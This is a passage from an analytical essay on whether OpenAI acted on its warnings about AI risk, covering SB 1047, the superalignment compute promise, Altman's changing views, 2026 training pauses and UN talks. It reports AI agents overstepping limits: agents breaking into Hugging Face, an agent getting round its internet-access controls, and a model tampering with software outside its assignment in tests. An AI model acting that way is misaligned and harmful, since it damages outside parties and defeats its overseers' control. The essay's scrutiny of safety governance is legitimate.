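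California's 2024 bill SB 1047 is a better test because it applied only to the most expensive models. According to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024), it called for extra safety checks on those that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill. Kwon argued that federal agencies were better equipped to handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He also wanted the United States to keep its lead over China.

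Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was exaggerating a little, since Kwon had objected to who would enforce the rules, namely the state's attorney general and a new state board. But Kwon also wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's goal of safe development. Two former OpenAI researchers wrote a letter criticising the company's position. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

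Kwon's argument would be strong if OpenAI had been pressing Congress for an equivalent federal law. He listed three bills that the company supported. One would give congressional backing to the government's new AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to resources for AI research, and the third was about AI education. As he described them, none would give officials the power Altman had asked the Senate for fifteen months earlier, to refuse or revoke licences.

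Kwon's comparison had changed too. He wrote that AI would transform the world as much as "the telephone or the internet", which the federal government also regulates. He cited Altman's July 2024 Washington Post article, but only for the suggestion that America might share AI with its allies. He left out Altman's suggestion of something like an IAEA for AI.

By May 2025 Altman sounded very different. At a hearing, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how much it would hurt America in the AI race to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system that required government approval of AI in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He may have been rejecting something broader than the licences he had proposed in 2023, but a licence for the most powerful models is also a form of prior approval. In August 2025, Brockman, who had co-signed the governance post, helped finance Leading the Future, a political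 fund that campaigns against many state AI laws.

OpenAI changed course again on 9 September 2026, when it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. This was bold, because the Trump administration disliked AI regulation. But that same week Senator Hawley opened an investigation into a July breach in which OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. National rules might also replace the state laws that Kwon had complained about. In April, critics had called OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to a Fortune headline. The September proposal is a better answer to them than anything the company had offered before, though it came only after the breach had made some sort of regulation look more likely.

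### The promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI had more control over its own research. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. Existing methods relied on people supervising the AI, which they would not be able to do once it was much smarter than they were. The team planned to build an automated researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then use vast amounts of compute to have it work on the problem.

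Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, another OpenAI researcher. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to that share. OpenAI's executives set the team's budget every quarter along with everyone else's, and routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

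It is hard to say exactly how far OpenAI fell short, because the company never told the team how it would count the 20 per cent. If OpenAI meant to provide a quarter of it each year, the team would get 5 per cent of the July 2023 total annually. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, that amount would be 2.5 per cent of the company's compute after one year, 1.25 per cent after two and about 0.6 per cent after three. On this reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving its safety team a shrinking share of its compute.

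Some staff have estimated that the team got 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute, which OpenAI has disputed. Even if the estimate is right, OpenAI may not have broken its word. A share of 2 per cent in the first year would satisfy the even-split reading if total compute had already grown two and a half times. One of Kahn's sources mentioned an even looser reading, in which the team might get 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of its compute in the fourth. OpenAI had also expected many other teams to contribute to the work, so their compute might count as well.

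But these defences are legalistic. Most people who read the announcement would have taken it as a promise to put a large part of OpenAI's resources into safety. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and then Leike resigned. That was before the year in which most of the compute might have come.

When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI was folding his team into its wider research. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. They wanted to emphasize rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building much more than theories about how to make future models safe.

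OpenAI's decision to spread its safety staff across the company has serious defenders. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta had done the same, arguing that safety work shouldn't sit in a silo, while critics thought a dedicated team was the best way to get the work resources. The Information found that several safety experts thought separating the superalignment team might have been a mistake from the beginning. It also noted that the new structure seemed to give Altman more power, and that he sat on the new committee advising the board on safety, which he left in September 2024.

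Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the shortage began before or after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. They also had reason to keep quiet, because people who left OpenAI had to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this clause and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never used it.

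Chips were scarce and competition was fierce, but OpenAI's executives decided how to divide the chips they had. They had promised the team the compute while describing the problem as a matter of human survival, and still gave other work priority. This is the clearest case in which OpenAI didn't act on its warnings.

### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman's writing also became more cheerful. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he argued that the takeoff towards superintelligence had begun and was so far much less strange than people had expected. He predicted that AI would have original insights in 2026 and robots would do real work in 2027. He ended by hoping that humanity would pass through superintelligence smoothly and "uneventfully".

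Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) described the message of Altman's 2025 essay as "AI is all upside". That isn't quite fair, because Altman wrote that people had to solve the safety problems before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. But his example of AI with the wrong goals was social media feeds. He, Brockman and Sutskever had written about existential risk two years earlier, but in this essay he didn't discuss extinction or propose an inspectorate.

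OpenAI explained its change in outlook in a post on safety that March. It had once thought of AGI as a single sudden moment, and now expected a series of gradually more useful systems. If that is right, a company can learn from small mistakes before it makes large ones, and has less need to get everything right in advance. The view is reasonable, and OpenAI had by then released several generations of models without a catastrophe, but it is also the view that best suits a company that wants to keep releasing products.

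His mood was not fixed, either. About six weeks after the essay he was telling Von about scientists who ask what they have done.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2023 Altman told Hawley that he would rather stop for a safety reason than pause for a set number of months, and in 2026 OpenAI found several such reasons.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that can carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which investigated independently, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level in the company's safety rules, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also paused some training of its latest models for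 two weeks. The company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra, which it had already classed as critical for hacking. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

OpenAI soon had to pause again. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round the controls on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI paused most other training and testing of its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within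 its permitted limits in internal tests.

OpenAI had little choice about the first response, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. The shelved release is better evidence that OpenAI takes its warnings seriously, since the reported reason was its own testing and the decision delayed a product that people would have paid for. No law required any of the pauses. The September pause had a condition for ending instead of a date, as Altman had told Hawley he preferred.

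But a pause at one company falls far short of the coordinated limit proposed in the 2023 governance post. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

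Altman had proposed the idea more than three years earlier, but he agreed to it only after a competitor had gone first. Although he had often cited rivals as a reason to hurry, this time a rival's move gave him a reason to slow down. The coordination described in the governance post was supposed to work this way, since each company gives up less by slowing down if the others do too.

A joint slowdown needs nearly all of the companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied within days that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Companies that agree to hold back their products might break antitrust law, so they would probably want a government behind the agreement. At the end of September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

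### Outside inspection and the United Nations

The governance post proposed voluntary rules as a first step towards an inspectorate, and AI companies have since agreed to some at least twice. In July 2023 the White House secured commitments on safety testing from OpenAI and other laboratories. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee them. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

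The British government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's model Astra before its release, with the company's protections against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on, although nobody had asked it to. OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily allowing the tests. But the institute published this result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. It may have told the company privately before then, but it had no power to stop the release. The authority that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever described in 2023 could have restricted it.

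On 23 September Altman briefed the UN Security Council, whose permanent members are the five recognised nuclear powers. According to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he said that competing countries had sometimes come together "in the face of a powerful new technology" and that this had to be one of those times. He was probably thinking of arms control, but the published quotes don't mention nuclear weapons, the IAEA or the Manhattan Project. The reports give only parts of the speech, so he may have mentioned them elsewhere in it.

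The historical comparisons Altman did make were gentler. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying AI could be "a new renaissance of creativity and discovery" or "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray". The Romanian news agency Mediafax, in *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*, also reported him as saying that OpenAI's people might be the creators of this technology but were not the heroes of the story, which is close to the opposite of what he told Metz in 2019.

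Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman called for global standards and said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. Amodei made the better-known promise from the Security Council meeting, to "slow down as much as necessary", as The Journal's *We will slow down as much as necessary* shows. Altman said that the industry should not accept too much risk just because the benefits seemed too great to delay, and that OpenAI would try to follow a "middle path" between blind optimism and doom.

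Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, disputed the argument Altman had been making since 2015. He told the council that it should not accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race. He said that "the race is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it.

No international body can inspect AI laboratories as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants, and no formal negotiations to create one appear to be under way. The UN panel created by the General Assembly in 2025 assesses scientific evidence and has no inspectors. The closest thing to a negotiation is between the United States and China, which agreed in late September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other and to hold talks on AI, with the next round due by November. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it wouldn't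 let either country check what the other was building.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a framework with "credible and independent oversight", and France's foreign minister called for an international framework to regulate AI. China's ambassador wanted stronger regulation and international cooperation. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), the United States opposed a global regulatory body, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told governments to build their own expertise and share best practice.

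The IAEA had American support from the start. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it to the United Nations in December 1953, and it was established in July 1957. OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar agency for AI in May 2023. The day before Altman spoke to the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.
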